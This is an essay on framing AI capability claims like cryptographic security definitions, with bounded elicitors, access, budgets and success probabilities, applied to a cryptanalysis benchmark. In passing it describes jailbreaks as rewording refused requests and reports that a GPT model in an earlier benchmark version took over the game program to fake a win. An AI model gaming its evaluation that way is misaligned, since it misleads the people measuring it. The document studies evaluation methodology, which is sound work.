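# Stating AI capability claims the way cryptography states security: bounded adversaries, budgets, access and success probabilities

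## How cryptography defines security against a bounded adversary

People who build, test or regulate AI systems often have to state what a model can do. They usually write "the model can do X" or "the model cannot do X", where X might be finding a flaw in a piece of software or planning a chemical synthesis. These statements leave out who was trying to get the model to do X, whether that person had a copy of the model or could only type questions into a public product, what resources the attempt took, and how often it worked. Two testers can accept all of each other's observations and still disagree about whether the model can do X, because one asked once and the other tried ten thousand times with better tools.

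Cryptography, the study of keeping messages private and authentic in the presence of an attacker, had a similar difficulty with the word "secure". Cryptographers now state how much computation an attacker may use and how often and in what way the attacker may interact with the system, then give an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success. For an AI model, the attacker corresponds to the elicitor, the person or program that tries to get the model to perform a task. Elicitation is everything the elicitor does to achieve this, such as prompting, repeated sampling and further training. Much of it uses a scaffold (also called a harness), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to take many steps.

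### Confidence before and after 1982

*On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) recounts that until 1982, cryptography consisted of schemes and attacks. Somebody proposed a cipher, clever people tried to break it, and confidence in the cipher could grow only if they failed.

Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, remembers trying to find out what Kerberos, an authentication service from MIT, was for. One of the papers he read was a play in four acts. Athena, a system developer, explains her protocol to Euripides, who finds flaws that she then goes away to fix. They repeat this until Euripides has no more complaints, and Kerberos is then ready. Rogaway and his colleague Mihir Bellare read every other paper they could find on the subject, and none defined the goal.

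Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, started from the goal that an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and has the ciphertext (the encrypted message) should get no information about the original text. They turned this goal into a mathematical definition and proved it equivalent to some very different-looking ones. They then gave an encryption scheme and proved that it met the definition, provided that a certain computational problem is hard. Their proof was a reduction, a recipe for turning any successful attack on the scheme into a solution of the hard problem. Rogaway dates the science of cryptography from this work, though he adds that he is simplifying the history and that no one paper deserves all the credit.

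### A first game: telling generated bits from random ones

Such a definition has to fix what kind of object is under discussion, what an attacker may do to it, and when the attack has worked. Rogaway shows how with the pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that should look random. In symbols,

G: {0,1}^n → {0,1}^N, with N > n ≥ 1,

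so G takes n bits and returns N bits. Cryptographers call this the syntax of the object, and it contains nothing about randomness. A function that takes any 100-bit seed and always returns 200 zeros satisfies it and therefore counts as a pseudorandom generator. Rogaway admits that this looks woefully inadequate and defends it anyway: nobody can state what an object should do before stating what the object is, so its type and its quality need separate definitions.

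The measure of quality comes from a security game, a precisely described experiment in which an adversary interacts with a system and either wins or loses. The adversary here is an algorithm D, which cryptographers call a distinguisher. It has access to an oracle, an interface that returns answers without showing how it produces them. Rogaway pictures a button. In game 1, each press of the button picks a fresh random seed s and returns G(s). In game 0, each press returns N truly random bits. D does not know which game is running. It presses the button as often as it likes, then outputs 1 if its verdict is game 1 and 0 if its verdict is game 0. Its advantage is

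Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 in game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in game 0].

Because of the subtraction, a distinguisher that always outputs 1 has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, even though it is correct every time in game 1. An advantage of 0.9 means that D tells the two games apart very well, while an advantage of 2^-40 (about one in a trillion) means that it barely tells them apart. If the advantage is negative, swapping D's outputs makes it positive.

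Against the all-zeros generator, D needs only one press. It outputs 1 if the string consists of 200 zeros, and 0 otherwise. In game 1, the string is always all zeros, so D always outputs 1. In game 0, the string is random, so D outputs 1 with probability 2^-200. The advantage is 1 − 2^-200, which is almost 1, so by this measure the all-zeros generator is about as bad as a generator can be. A generator that always returned the same random-looking string would do no better, since D could have that string written into its code.

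### The chosen-plaintext game for encryption

Bellare and Rogaway explain in *Symmetric Encryption*, a chapter of their lecture notes, that secure encryption can't be defined by listing everything that must be hard for an attacker, because the list never ends. Besides recovering the key, an attacker might read messages without it, or learn only part of a message. Suppose an investor sends a broker one bit per stock, 1 for buy and 0 for sell. An attacker who learns the first bit knows one decision, and one who learns only the sum of the bits knows how many stocks the investor is buying. Even revealing that two messages are the same can be too much. If a missile command centre only ever sends "fire" or "don't fire", and its cipher turns the same message into the same ciphertext every time, an observer who has seen one launch can read every later message.

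Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, replaced the list with one contest, left-or-right indistinguishability under a chosen-plaintext attack. It runs as follows:

1. The game draws a secret key at random and tosses a coin, whose result (left or right) then stays the same to the end. The adversary sees neither the key nor the coin.
2. The adversary submits a pair of messages of equal length. The lengths must match because nobody asks encryption to hide how long a message is.
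3. The oracle encrypts the left message if the coin came up left and the right message if it came up right, and returns the ciphertext.
4. The adversary studies the ciphertext and submits another pair, which may depend on everything it has received so far. It can do this q times in all.
5. The adversary outputs a guess, left or right, and wins if the guess matches the coin.

A guesser with no information wins half the time, so the advantage measures the excess over one half, stretched to run up to 1:

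Adv(A) = 2 × Pr[A guesses correctly] − 1.

An adversary that is correct 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5. Bellare and Rogaway prove that this advantage equals the difference between two probabilities, as it does for the generator, with "right" and "left" replacing game 1 and game 0.

The adversary in this game chooses both messages, which real eavesdroppers can rarely do. Cryptographers give it this power because a scheme that withstands a stronger attacker also withstands a weaker one. (A stronger version of the game adds an oracle that decrypts.) Letting the adversary choose the messages also makes flaws easier to find. Suppose a cipher keeps no memory and uses no randomness, so that a given message always produces the same ciphertext. The adversary picks two different messages X and Y of equal length and submits the pair (X, Y), then the pair (Y, Y). If the coin selects right, the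 oracle encrypts Y twice and the two ciphertexts are identical. If it selects left, the oracle encrypts X and then Y, and the ciphertexts must differ, or the legitimate receiver could not decrypt them. By comparing the ciphertexts, the adversary guesses correctly every time, so two short queries give it an advantage of 1, however strong the components inside the cipher. Encryption therefore has to involve fresh randomness or a counter, which goes against the old picture of a code as a fixed table from messages to ciphertexts.

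The adversary's resources in this game are its running time, the number of queries it makes, and the total length of those queries. By convention, the running time includes the length of the adversary's program. Earlier work neglected the queries because an algorithm cannot make more queries than it has time for. Bellare and colleagues count queries separately because, in practice, an attacker can usually buy more computing power, while genuine pairs of message and ciphertext are harder to get.

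The definition limits the adversary's resources but not its method. An upper bound on the advantage of every adversary within a given budget therefore covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, which makes it a much stronger claim than a report that all known attacks fail.

### Why the adversary needs a budget

Without a limit on resources, some adversary wins almost all of these games. For the generator, Rogaway considers a distinguisher that asks for one string Y and then tries all 2^n seeds, outputting 1 if any of them produces Y. It always finds a match in game 1, but in game 0 it finds one with probability at most 2^(n−N), because the generator has at most 2^n possible outputs among 2^N strings. Its advantage is therefore at least 1 − 2^(n−N), which is never below one half, and is at least 1 − 2^-100 for a generator that stretches 100 bits to 200. This bound holds however G is designed,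 so the only obstacle to the attack in the 100-bit case is the 2^100 steps it takes.

Ciphers with a finite key have the same weakness, since an attacker with a few known examples can try every key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) has 56-bit keys. In *Pseudorandom Functions*, another chapter of the notes, Bellare and Rogaway estimate that finding the key this way takes two examples and the time of about 2^55 DES computations. Linear cryptanalysis, a subtler method, finds the key with probability at least one half after about 2^44 computations, but it needs 2^44 examples. An attacker can thus use more data to save time, and a single figure for "effort" would not show which attack is practical.

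Claude Shannon showed that a one-time pad, a cipher that uses one fresh random key bit for every bit of message, gives an attacker no information about the message, however much computing power the attacker has. But perfect secrecy of this kind requires a key as long as all the data the parties will ever encrypt, and few people can distribute such keys. Everybody else uses a short key and accepts that an attacker with enough resources could break the cipher. The notes therefore treat security as "a function of the resources invested by an attacker" rather than a yes-or-no property.

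### Asymptotic and concrete security

Cryptographers would be content if every reasonable adversary had an insignificant advantage. They have two ways of handling the words "reasonable" and "insignificant".

The older way of defining security is asymptotic. It applies to a family of schemes indexed by a security parameter n, such as the length of the key or seed, and describes what happens as n grows without limit. An adversary is reasonable if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n^2 or n^5. An advantage ε(n) is negligible if, for every positive c, it eventually falls below n^-c and stays there. For example, 2^-n is negligible but n^-10 is not. A scheme is secure if every polynomial-time adversary has only negligible advantage. This definition classifies each scheme as secure or not, and it suited the theoretical computer scientists who founded the subject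 because they already analyzed running times asymptotically.

The asymptotic definition of security gives little guidance about any particular key length. An attack that needs n^20 steps runs in polynomial time, so a scheme it breaks is not asymptotically secure. Yet at n = 128 the attack needs 2^140 steps, which is more than trying all 2^128 keys. Bellare and colleagues compare a cryptographer who cares only whether attacks run in polynomial time to a computer scientist who learns that a problem has a polynomial-time algorithm and never asks how fast the best one is.

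Many ciphers in daily use also come in only one size or a few, so there is no n to send to infinity. The asymptotic definition doesn't work for them, because some adversary always breaks a fixed finite cipher in constant time, even if nobody can write that adversary down. Proofs about systems built from such ciphers are still possible if they use concrete numbers instead of limits. Rogaway recalls that he and Bellare at first thought the constant-time adversary ruled out any such proof, but they soon decided that this conclusion was wrong, even though each step of the argument was correct.

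Concrete security does so. For one fixed scheme, Bellare and colleagues define an advantage function, the largest advantage that any adversary achieves within stated limits:

Adv(t, q, μ) is the maximum of Adv(A) over all adversaries A that run in time at most t and make at most q queries totaling at most μ bits.

(They track ciphertext lengths in slightly more detail than this.) The same paper also contains an asymptotic definition. The two approaches are closer than they may seem, since Rogaway points out that an asymptotic proof usually contains a concrete one, which an experienced reader can extract. He thinks the choice between them mattered more for the culture of the field. In his view, asymptotic language put practitioners off and encouraged theorists to build schemes too slow to use, while explicit numbers gave people a reason to look for tighter bounds on the ciphers already in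 service.

### A worked bound for AES-128

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a block cipher: under a given key it turns each block of fixed length into another block of the same length, and no two inputs share an output. The version AES-128 has keys of 128 bits and blocks of 128 bits. In the relevant game, the adversary may submit blocks of its choice to an oracle, which applies either AES under a random secret key or a permutation drawn at random from all the permutations of 128-bit blocks. The adversary has to tell which. Bellare and Rogaway offer this conjecture about how well it can do:

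Adv(B) ≤ c1 × (t/T)/2^128 + c2 × q/2^128

The symbols have these meanings:

- B is any adversary at all that keeps within the limits t and q, and Adv(B) is its advantage in the game just described.
- t is the time B may spend, and T is the time of one AES computation on the same machine. Their ratio t/T expresses the budget in AES computations, so that the speed of the hardware drops out.
- q is the number of blocks B may submit to the oracle.
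- 2^128 is the number of possible keys, and also the number of possible blocks.
- c1 and c2 are constants that depend only on the model of computation. For a rough figure one can set both to 1.

The t/T term is the success probability of plain key search, since trying t/T of the 2^128 keys finds the correct one with probability (t/T)/2^128. The q term allows for attacks that work better with many examples.

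If the adversary can make 2^80 AES computations and 2^40 queries, the time part of the bound is 2^80/2^128 = 2^-48. The query part is 2^40/2^128 = 2^-88, which is about a trillion times smaller and can be ignored. The bound is therefore about 2^-48, or one chance in 280 trillion. This budget is enormous but conceivable. A machine that performed a trillion AES computations a second would need about 38,000 years to complete 2^80 of them, and a million such machines would need two weeks. The queries come to roughly 18 terabytes of data, all under one key.

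With q held at 2^40, the bound moves with the computing budget like this:

| AES computations (t/T) | Bound on the advantage | Roughly one chance in |
|---|---|---|
| 2^60 | 2^-68 | 300 billion billion |
| 2^80 | 2^-48 | 280 trillion |
| 2^100 | 2^-28 | 270 million |
| 2^120 | 2^-8 | 256 |

For DES, the notes suggest the same formula with denominators of 2^55 for the time part and 2^40 for the query part, because of the two attacks described above. At 2^40 queries, the query part alone reaches 1, so the inequality no longer rules anything out, and an adversary with almost no chance against AES-128 might break DES outright.

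The number also depends on the game. Suppose the adversary must tell AES from a random function instead of a random permutation. A random function eventually returns the same output for two different inputs, and AES under one key never does, so an adversary can submit many distinct blocks and watch for repeats. By the birthday paradox, repeats become likely at around 2^64 queries, and the query part of the conjecture changes from q/2^128 to q^2/2^128. At 2^40 queries, that part rises from 2^-88 to 2^-48, even though the cipher and the budget are the same.

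Suppose an engineer wants to use one key to encrypt 2^30 messages of a kilobyte each, about a terabyte in all, with AES in counter mode, a standard way of applying a block cipher to long messages. Bellare and Rogaway prove by reduction that an adversary's advantage in the left-or-right game is at most the advantage of a related adversary against AES itself, plus 0.5σ^2/2^128, where σ is the number of blocks. A terabyte is 2^36 blocks, so if no attack on AES does better than watching for repeats, the total is below 2^-55. At 2^64 blocks the total exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, so the engineer should change the key long before then.

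These security claims depend on an inequality that nobody has proved. Bellare and Rogaway stress that their own inequalities are conjectures and that highly effective attacks could exist. People believe AES is secure for reasons other than proof.

### Who decides what counts as secure

The table doesn't mark a point at which AES-128 stops being secure. Rogaway considers this a strength of the concrete approach, which never defines "reasonable" or "insignificant" and so cannot define when an object is secure. In his view, the advantage already measures security, and going on to declare a scheme secure or insecure is often unnecessary and even artificial. The scheme's user makes that judgment informally. A shop protecting this week's orders and a ministry protecting files for fifty years could accept every figure in the table and still choose different ciphers.

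Rogaway also claims that definitions can be worth having even where there are no theorems, which matters more to anyone borrowing the form for a field without proofs. Definitions help people communicate, because an engineer can convey a great deal in a few words by asking for a scheme that meets a named definition. They also help people find attacks. Rogaway's example is authenticated encryption, which should keep a message private and also prevent forgeries. For decades practitioners assumed that one simply did both things, and nobody defined the combined goal until about 2000. Shortly afterwards the US National Security Agency released its own efficient scheme through the standards body NIST. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and another group also broke it right away. He credits the definition, because an attacker who has the rules of the game and the winning condition in writing can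 look for a strategy that follows the rules and still wins.

That view comes from someone who has spent his career writing definitions, in a field where theorems soon followed them. But the method has also been used outside encryption. In *Secrecy and Verifiability*, Keeler and Smyth (2026) use games to define what an electronic election should guarantee, namely that nobody learns how a person voted and that anyone can check the count. Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, suspects that definitions could change the character of other fields too.

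Rogaway does not expect the first attempts at a definition to be correct. He and Bellare once defined what it means to distribute a session key (a key for one short conversation) securely, and in their game the adversary had to test the key with its last query. As mathematicians, they saw nothing wrong with this. Then a colleague, Rackoff, gave an example where the definition was too weak to protect certain applications that later used the key. Rogaway and Bellare traced the fault to the requirement that the test come last, and removed it.

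## A capability claim written as a game

To turn "this model can find flaws in software" into the kind of claim that cryptographers make, a tester has to settle seven things:

- M is one fixed version of the model. If the developer trains it further, the result is a different model and needs its own claim.
- D is the distribution the tasks come from, for example a random draw from a list of 200 programs.
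- W is the winning condition, the rule that decides whether an attempt counts as a success.
- O is the access level, meaning what the elicitor may do with M. Some elicitors can only send prompts to a public product. Others hold the weights, the numbers that training produced and that make up the model.
- B is the budget, the limit on what the elicitor may spend in queries, tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), computation, money, time and expert labour.
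- p is the success probability.
- p0 is the baseline, the success rate without M.

The claim might read as follows, with invented numbers. A program is drawn at random from a list of 200, each with one known flaw. Some elicitor who can only send prompts, and who spends at most $50 and four hours, succeeds at least 30% of the time in getting M to produce an input that triggers the flaw. People with the same money and time but without M succeed 2% of the time.

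The claim also has to define what counts as part of M. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, and treat everything else, including content filters and the procedure for sampling outputs, as conditions around it. The template can do the same, counting software that the elicitor chooses as part of the elicitor and filters that the developer imposes as part of O.

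The game itself is short:

1. The game draws a task from D and hands it to the elicitor E.
2. E works on the task with M, in the ways O allows, until it submits an answer or uses up B.
3. E wins if the answer satisfies W.

E's success rate is its chance of winning, taken over the draw of the task and any randomness in M and in E. The capability is the success rate of the best elicitor:

Cap(M; O, B) is the maximum of Pr[E wins using M] over all elicitors E that stay within access O and budget B.

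The notation omits D and W for brevity, but Cap is undefined until both are fixed. The definition copies the advantage function of Bellare and colleagues, with elicitors in place of adversaries. E is a complete procedure, including the person, the prompts and the scaffold. It may adapt to the task it receives, but the resources it uses to adapt count against B.

### Working through the model

A cipher's adversary attacks the scheme, and its success shows that something is wrong with the cipher. An elicitor uses the model to perform a task, and it wins when the model does well. Whether a high value of Cap is good therefore depends on the task. A hospital buying a model to read scans wants a high value, while a regulator worried about new pathogens wants a low one.

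The chosen-plaintext game has two parties, the adversary and the game that holds the key. A capability game adds the model as a third, and the elicitor may need little help from it. For example, a professional cryptanalyst using a weak chatbot will still break some ciphers. The template therefore includes p0, the part of the success rate that is not due to the model, as a baseline like the one half in the guessing game.

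An encryption oracle also answers every permitted query according to its specification. A language model may refuse, and the company that serves it may filter its inputs and outputs. The elicitor then has to get past the safeguards while still relying on the model to do the task. Someone who rewords a forbidden request until M complies (a jailbreak) resembles a cipher's adversary until that point, but then depends on M being good at the task.

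### "Can" and "cannot"

The two kinds of claim differ in their quantifier:

- "Can": some elicitor within O and B succeeds with probability at least p. In symbols, Cap(M; O, B) ≥ p.
- "Cannot": every elicitor within O and B succeeds with probability below ε. In symbols, Cap(M; O, B) < ε.

To support a "can" claim, a tester presents one elicitor and measures how often it wins. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence for a "cannot" claim. If a laboratory tries five scaffolds without success, the best elicitor may still be among the enormous number it did not try. Apart from sampling error, every test result gives only a lower bound on Cap, so an upper bound needs a separate justification.

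Writing the claims this way removes the disagreement between the tester who asked once and the tester who tried ten thousand times. Both can be right, because M may be unable to do X within a budget of one prompt but able to do it within ten thousand.

If ε is smaller than p, neither claim holds when the success probability falls between them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes a model's reasoning, similarly sorts tasks by the model's success probability under a computing budget. Tasks below a threshold near zero count as statistically impossible, tasks above a higher threshold count as reliably solved, and tasks in between are at the frontier of the model's learning. If the thresholds were 1% and 90%, for example, a model that solves a task 20% of the time would meet neither the standard for "can" nor the one for "cannot". Saying so seems more informative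 than forcing a yes or a no.

### When the budget or the access changes

Nobody has to spend a whole budget, so every elicitor that fits within a small one also fits within a larger one. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. Hence

if B ≤ B′ and O ⊆ O′, then Cap(M; O, B) ≤ Cap(M; O′, B′).

A "can" claim therefore also holds for larger budgets and wider access, and a "cannot" claim for smaller budgets and narrower access. Neither necessarily holds in the other direction. For example, a "cannot" claim about people who only send prompts does not establish that somebody with the weights would also fail.

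B ≤ B′ has to hold for every item in the budget, so a budget with ten times the money and half the time is neither larger nor smaller than the original. Wider access also has to include the old access. For example, someone with the weights can usually reproduce anything a prompt-only user does, but they need hardware to run the model and may lack the search tools that came with the product.

For a single task, repetition gives a numerical relation between budget and success probability. Suppose the elicitor can recognize a success, and a failed attempt has no consequence beyond using its share of the budget. An elicitor that wins with probability p on budget B can then start afresh k times on budget kB, and wins at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Conversely, if no elicitor reaches success probability ε on budget kB, then none reaches 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/k), or roughly ε/k, on budget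 B, because repeating such an elicitor k times would reach ε.

In the table below, a test has shown that some elicitor using M has a 10% chance of solving task X in ten hours. For task Y, somebody has justified the claim that every elicitor using M has less than a 1% chance of success in 100 hours. The other entries are calculated from these two.

| Budget | Cap on task X | Cap on task Y |
|---|---|---|
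| 1 hour | no lower bound | below 0.01% |
| 10 hours | at least 10% (given) | below 0.1% |
| 100 hours | at least 65% | below 1% (given) |
| 1,000 hours | at least 99.99% | no upper bound |

The assumptions behind these numbers can fail. If the company suspends an account after one suspicious request, there may be no second attempt. The calculation is also wrong when the success rate is an average over many tasks. A model that always solves 10% of the tasks in D and never solves the rest has a success rate of 10%, and repeating each task a thousand times does not raise that rate. Only the plain inequality still holds in that case.

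### A benchmark made of security games

The template is easiest to fill in when the tasks are themselves security games. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can break real cryptographic schemes, most of them losing entries in four competitions that NIST ran to choose standards. Its 191 tasks fall into two tiers. Tier 1 has 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 has 142 schemes for which the team found no published attack fast enough to count, each at full strength and in three weakened versions.

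The model works inside a scaffold that lets it run commands on a computer. It can read the scheme's source code, but a separate program, the challenger, holds the secret keys and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The model picks a game to try to win, such as recovering the key or forging a message, and submits an attack script, which a verifier then runs against fresh secrets. This setup contains two games, one inside the other. In the inner game, the script is the adversary, in cryptography's sense, and attacks the scheme. In the outer game, the researchers, with their scaffold and instructions, are the elicitor and use the model to obtain the script.

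For one of the models, the template reads:

| Part | Tier 1 test |
|---|---|
| M | Claude Mythos 5, a model from the company Anthropic |
| D | the 49 schemes with known practical attacks |
| W | the script wins one of the permitted games against fresh secrets |
| O | prompts through a standard scaffold, under an arrangement with Anthropic researchers |
| B | two runs per scheme, each with two hours for the model, two hours for the script, 8 processor cores and 20 GB of memory |
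| p | 42 of 49, or 86% |
| p0 | about 0.1% by guessing in left-or-right games, practically zero for finding a key |

B includes two runs because the team counts a scheme as broken if either run succeeds. The 0.1% comes from the winning condition for left-or-right games. Random guessing wins half of these games on average, so the verifier plays 20 and requires at least 17 wins, which guessing achieves in about one of every 800 sets of 20.

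The threshold guards well against luck but is far stricter than cryptography's own standard. Cryptographers would consider a cipher broken if a script could guess correctly 75% of the time, yet such a script reaches 17 wins in only about 23% of verifications. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that more games would separate small advantages from luck but would take more computing time.

The five models tested broke between 65% and 86% of Tier 1. Between them, they also broke 14 Tier 2 schemes at full strength. Ten of these breaks exploited programming errors in the published code, two exploited gaps in the written specification, and only two exposed design flaws. In one of those two, Mythos 5 and the related model Sonnet 5 independently recovered the full key of a scheme called SpoC with the same two queries, an attack the team believes nobody had reported. All 14 breaks satisfy W, so anyone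 who cares only about design flaws needs a narrower winning condition. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that ran the game and made it report a win, which the verifier accepted.

The team then gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two:

| Budget | Tier 1 | Tier 2 easy | Tier 2 medium | Tier 2 hard | Tier 2 full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
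| 2 hours | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| 16 hours | 95.9% | 48.6% | 30.7% | 22.5% | 15.6% |

Every column rises, as the inequality for Cap suggests. In Tier 2, 57 tasks went from loss to win, but 12 went from win to loss. The researchers attribute those 12 to chance.

The results were stranger in a test on AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. The attack script could query one hidden secret under a limited number of public settings, and each setting gave it more equations about the secret. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 won with about 256 settings and lost with 150. Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 lost with 256 but won with 150 and with 25. No model won with 15 or 11.

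Cap cannot behave like that, because a script with 256 settings can use 25 and ignore the others. The losses at the high end reflect how particular runs went. According to Fluri and colleagues, models with a correct attack tended to win when they wrote their own small equation solver, and to lose when they passed the equations to a general-purpose mathematics package, which ran out of memory or never finished. A careful report would count the win at 25 settings as a win at every larger number, and treat the loss at 256 as a failure of elicitation.

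Access mattered too. The team could not evaluate GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because safeguards blocked the runs. Recording this as "these models cannot do cryptanalysis" would confuse O with M.

### The closest published formalism

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, have written a general security game for AI systems. A set of flags called ATK lists what the adversary may do:

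- see_model: inspect the trained model.
- black_box: send queries to the model before the final attempt.
- inject_learn: replace training data in a given round.
- inject_infer: choose the context, the material that accompanies the user's prompt.

In the game, the model trains over several rounds, and the adversary sees or alters whatever its flags permit. The adversary then submits a prompt, with a context if its flags allow one, and the model returns a result. A rule φ decides whether the prompt, context and result together are acceptable, which covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. The adversary wins if φ rejects them, but a second rule, ψ, cancels trivial wins. For example, an adversary that has trained the model on the claim that elephants can fly does not win when the model repeats it.

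The advantage subtracts the failures that would happen anyway. Let c be the model's completeness, a probability with which it is sure to give an acceptable result when the prompt and context come from an efficient algorithm that has had no contact with the model. (Villa and colleagues write p for this.) Then

Adv = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − c).

If c is 0.95 and an adversary makes the model fail 30% of the time, its advantage is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Their Definition 3 calls a system ε-ATK-ψ-secure if every probabilistic polynomial-time adversary has an advantage of at most ε.

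This game already contains much of the template, since ATK is an access level, φ supplies the winning condition and 1 − c is a baseline. The adversary works against the system, as in cryptography, but because φ covers harmlessness, an adversary who extracts working instructions for a poison also wins. A narrower φ would make the game about a single dangerous capability. Villa and colleagues admit that nobody can program φ, whereas the verifier in *CryptanalysisBench* only has to run the script.

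The budget is the weak part, because "polynomial time" needs a size parameter that can grow. The textbook chosen-plaintext game that Fluri and colleagues reprint gives the key generator and the adversary such a parameter, n. The game of Villa and colleagues has none, although one of their proofs uses n for the size of the training corpus. A deployed model has no such parameter either, because its number of weights and maximum input length are fixed.

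With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, there are 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens. No computer will ever try them all, but 10^100 is a constant, so an adversary that tries them all runs in constant time under asymptotic analysis. So does an adversary with the most damaging prompt written into its program. Definition 3 therefore excludes no adversary when applied to a deployed model, and a system meets it only if no sufficiently damaging input exists. Fixed ciphers have the same problem with constant-time adversaries, and using concrete numbers solves it in both cases.

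Since ε is already a number, making Definition 3 concrete only requires numbers for the adversary. One could define Adv(ATK; t, q, ℓ) as the largest advantage of any adversary that has the flags in ATK, runs for time t and makes q queries totaling ℓ tokens. If the adversary can alter the training data, the number of altered documents should be a parameter too. A company could then claim that an outsider with black_box access and 10,000 queries has an advantage of at most 5%, and a rival could try to refute it.

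Villa and colleagues discuss some of these resource requirements in an appendix, outside the definition. They suggest reporting an attack's success probability per prompt and the number of prompts needed for near-certain success, which they estimate as about one divided by that probability. That estimate is too low. If an attack has a 1 in 200 chance of working on each attempt, the first success takes 200 attempts on average, but the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts is only 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 600 attempts.

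Concrete numbers would also change how their main theorem reads, which concerns a system where one model proposes answers and another filters them. An adversary's chance of making the pair fail is at most the sum of the chances of making each part fail, so if no adversary can push either above 2%, the pair's chance of failing is at most 4%. The proof is a reduction that turns an adversary against the pair into adversaries against the parts. If the original adversary can inspect or query the finished system, each new adversary has to train the other part itself so that it can imitate that system.

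Polynomial-time analysis ignores the cost of training a language model. In an analysis with concrete budgets, a guarantee for the pair against an adversary with $1,000 would require a guarantee for each part against an adversary with $1,000 plus enough money to train a language model.

### Does the capability belong to the model?

Many people will feel that Cap describes the wrong thing, because they think a model either has a capability or lacks it, and budgets and access only affect how well a tester can detect it. Harding and Sharadin give a careful version of this view, in which a model has a capability to do X, roughly, just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

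"Trying" to do X here means that being directed at X best explains the model's output, and it implies nothing about a mind. One test is whether the output changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording does. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it wasn't adding.

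There are good reasons for this view. A person who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery doesn't lose the ability in a badly lit room. Likewise, a better prompt can raise a model's score without changing its weights, so it seems natural to say that the prompt revealed an ability the model already had. The sixteen-hour runs of Mythos 5 fit this description. In about 49 of the 57 tasks that it lost in two hours but won in sixteen, the model had already found the weakness in the two-hour run and lacked only the time to exploit it.

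An underlying ability should also help to predict performance on new tasks, but a success rate on one D predicts it poorly. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) estimates several abilities at once from the pattern of a system's successes and the demands of each task. It finds very different ability levels in systems with similar overall scores. If two models both score 60% on D, one because it reasons well and the other because it remembers well, their scores could differ on the next set of tasks, and Cap on D would not predict this.

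But somebody who has to make a decision needs the relative claim. Under Harding and Sharadin's full definition, a model has a capability if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. As in a "can" claim, these conditions only have to exist, however much work it takes to create them. A model that does X on request and one that does X only after experts have worked on the prompt for a year would both have the capability. A company deciding whether to sell guarded access or publish the weights has to treat these two models differently.

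Harding and Sharadin allow for such claims. They distinguish "M is able to do X" from "U is able to do X using M", where U is a user, and leave the second to other work. They also allow claims about a particular deployment. These claims hold fixed whatever the developer controls and let the prompts vary, which is close to fixing O.

The data also give little support for a single intrinsic ranking of models. Fluri and colleagues reran three models on Tier 1 with a description of the known attack in the working directory. Opus 4.8 went from 36 schemes to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40 and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44, so the weakest of the three became the strongest. The one-task lead over Mythos 5 could be luck, and in nearly half of the solved tasks the model never opened the document. Still, Opus 4.8 went from one scheme behind Sonnet 5 to five ahead, so a buyer choosing between them would want to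 know whether the staff will have the literature at hand.

The relative claim must not give M credit for successes like the 57. The baseline accounts for these, since a user who writes the answer into the prompt could have submitted it without M. Memorized answers are harder to handle, and the right treatment depends on the decision. If the concern is that M will give out the recipe for a toxin, it doesn't matter whether M recites the recipe or works it out. The difference matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether M will break next year's ciphers, and they should fill D with schemes whose attacks M cannot have read. AIMer was such a scheme in *CryptanalysisBench*, because the efficient attack on it appeared only after the models' stated training cutoffs.

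An account of underlying abilities would then be most useful for estimating Cap at budgets and on tasks that nobody has tested.

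## A prompt that exists and a prompt someone can find

The definition of Cap counts everything an elicitor does after receiving a task against its budget, but not what somebody built into it beforehand, such as a prompt that took months to write. Cryptographers call such built-in information advice. Because Cap is a maximum over all elicitors, it also covers elicitors whose advice nobody has or could ever obtain. Cryptographers ran into the same problem, most visibly with hash functions.

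### Two strings that nobody knows

A hash function turns a string of any length into a fingerprint with a fixed length of n bits. Software that signs a document usually signs only the fingerprint. An attacker who finds a harmless document and a harmful one with the same fingerprint (a collision) can therefore get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the harmful one.

In the obvious security game, the adversary must output two different strings with the same fingerprint. Such strings must exist, because there are more strings of at most n bits than fingerprints. Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that a short, fast program therefore wins every time by printing two such strings stored in its code. The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* gives the program for SHA-512, a standard hash function, with most of both strings left out. The complete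 program exists, but as far as anyone knows, nobody can write it.

The best adversary's advantage is 1 for every hash function. Rogaway says that when people call a hash function collision-resistant, they mean that nobody knows an efficient way to find a collision, but human knowledge seems to lie outside mathematics.

### Attacks that cost too much to find

Many cryptographers regarded the problem as peculiar to hash functions. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) showed that ciphers have it too.

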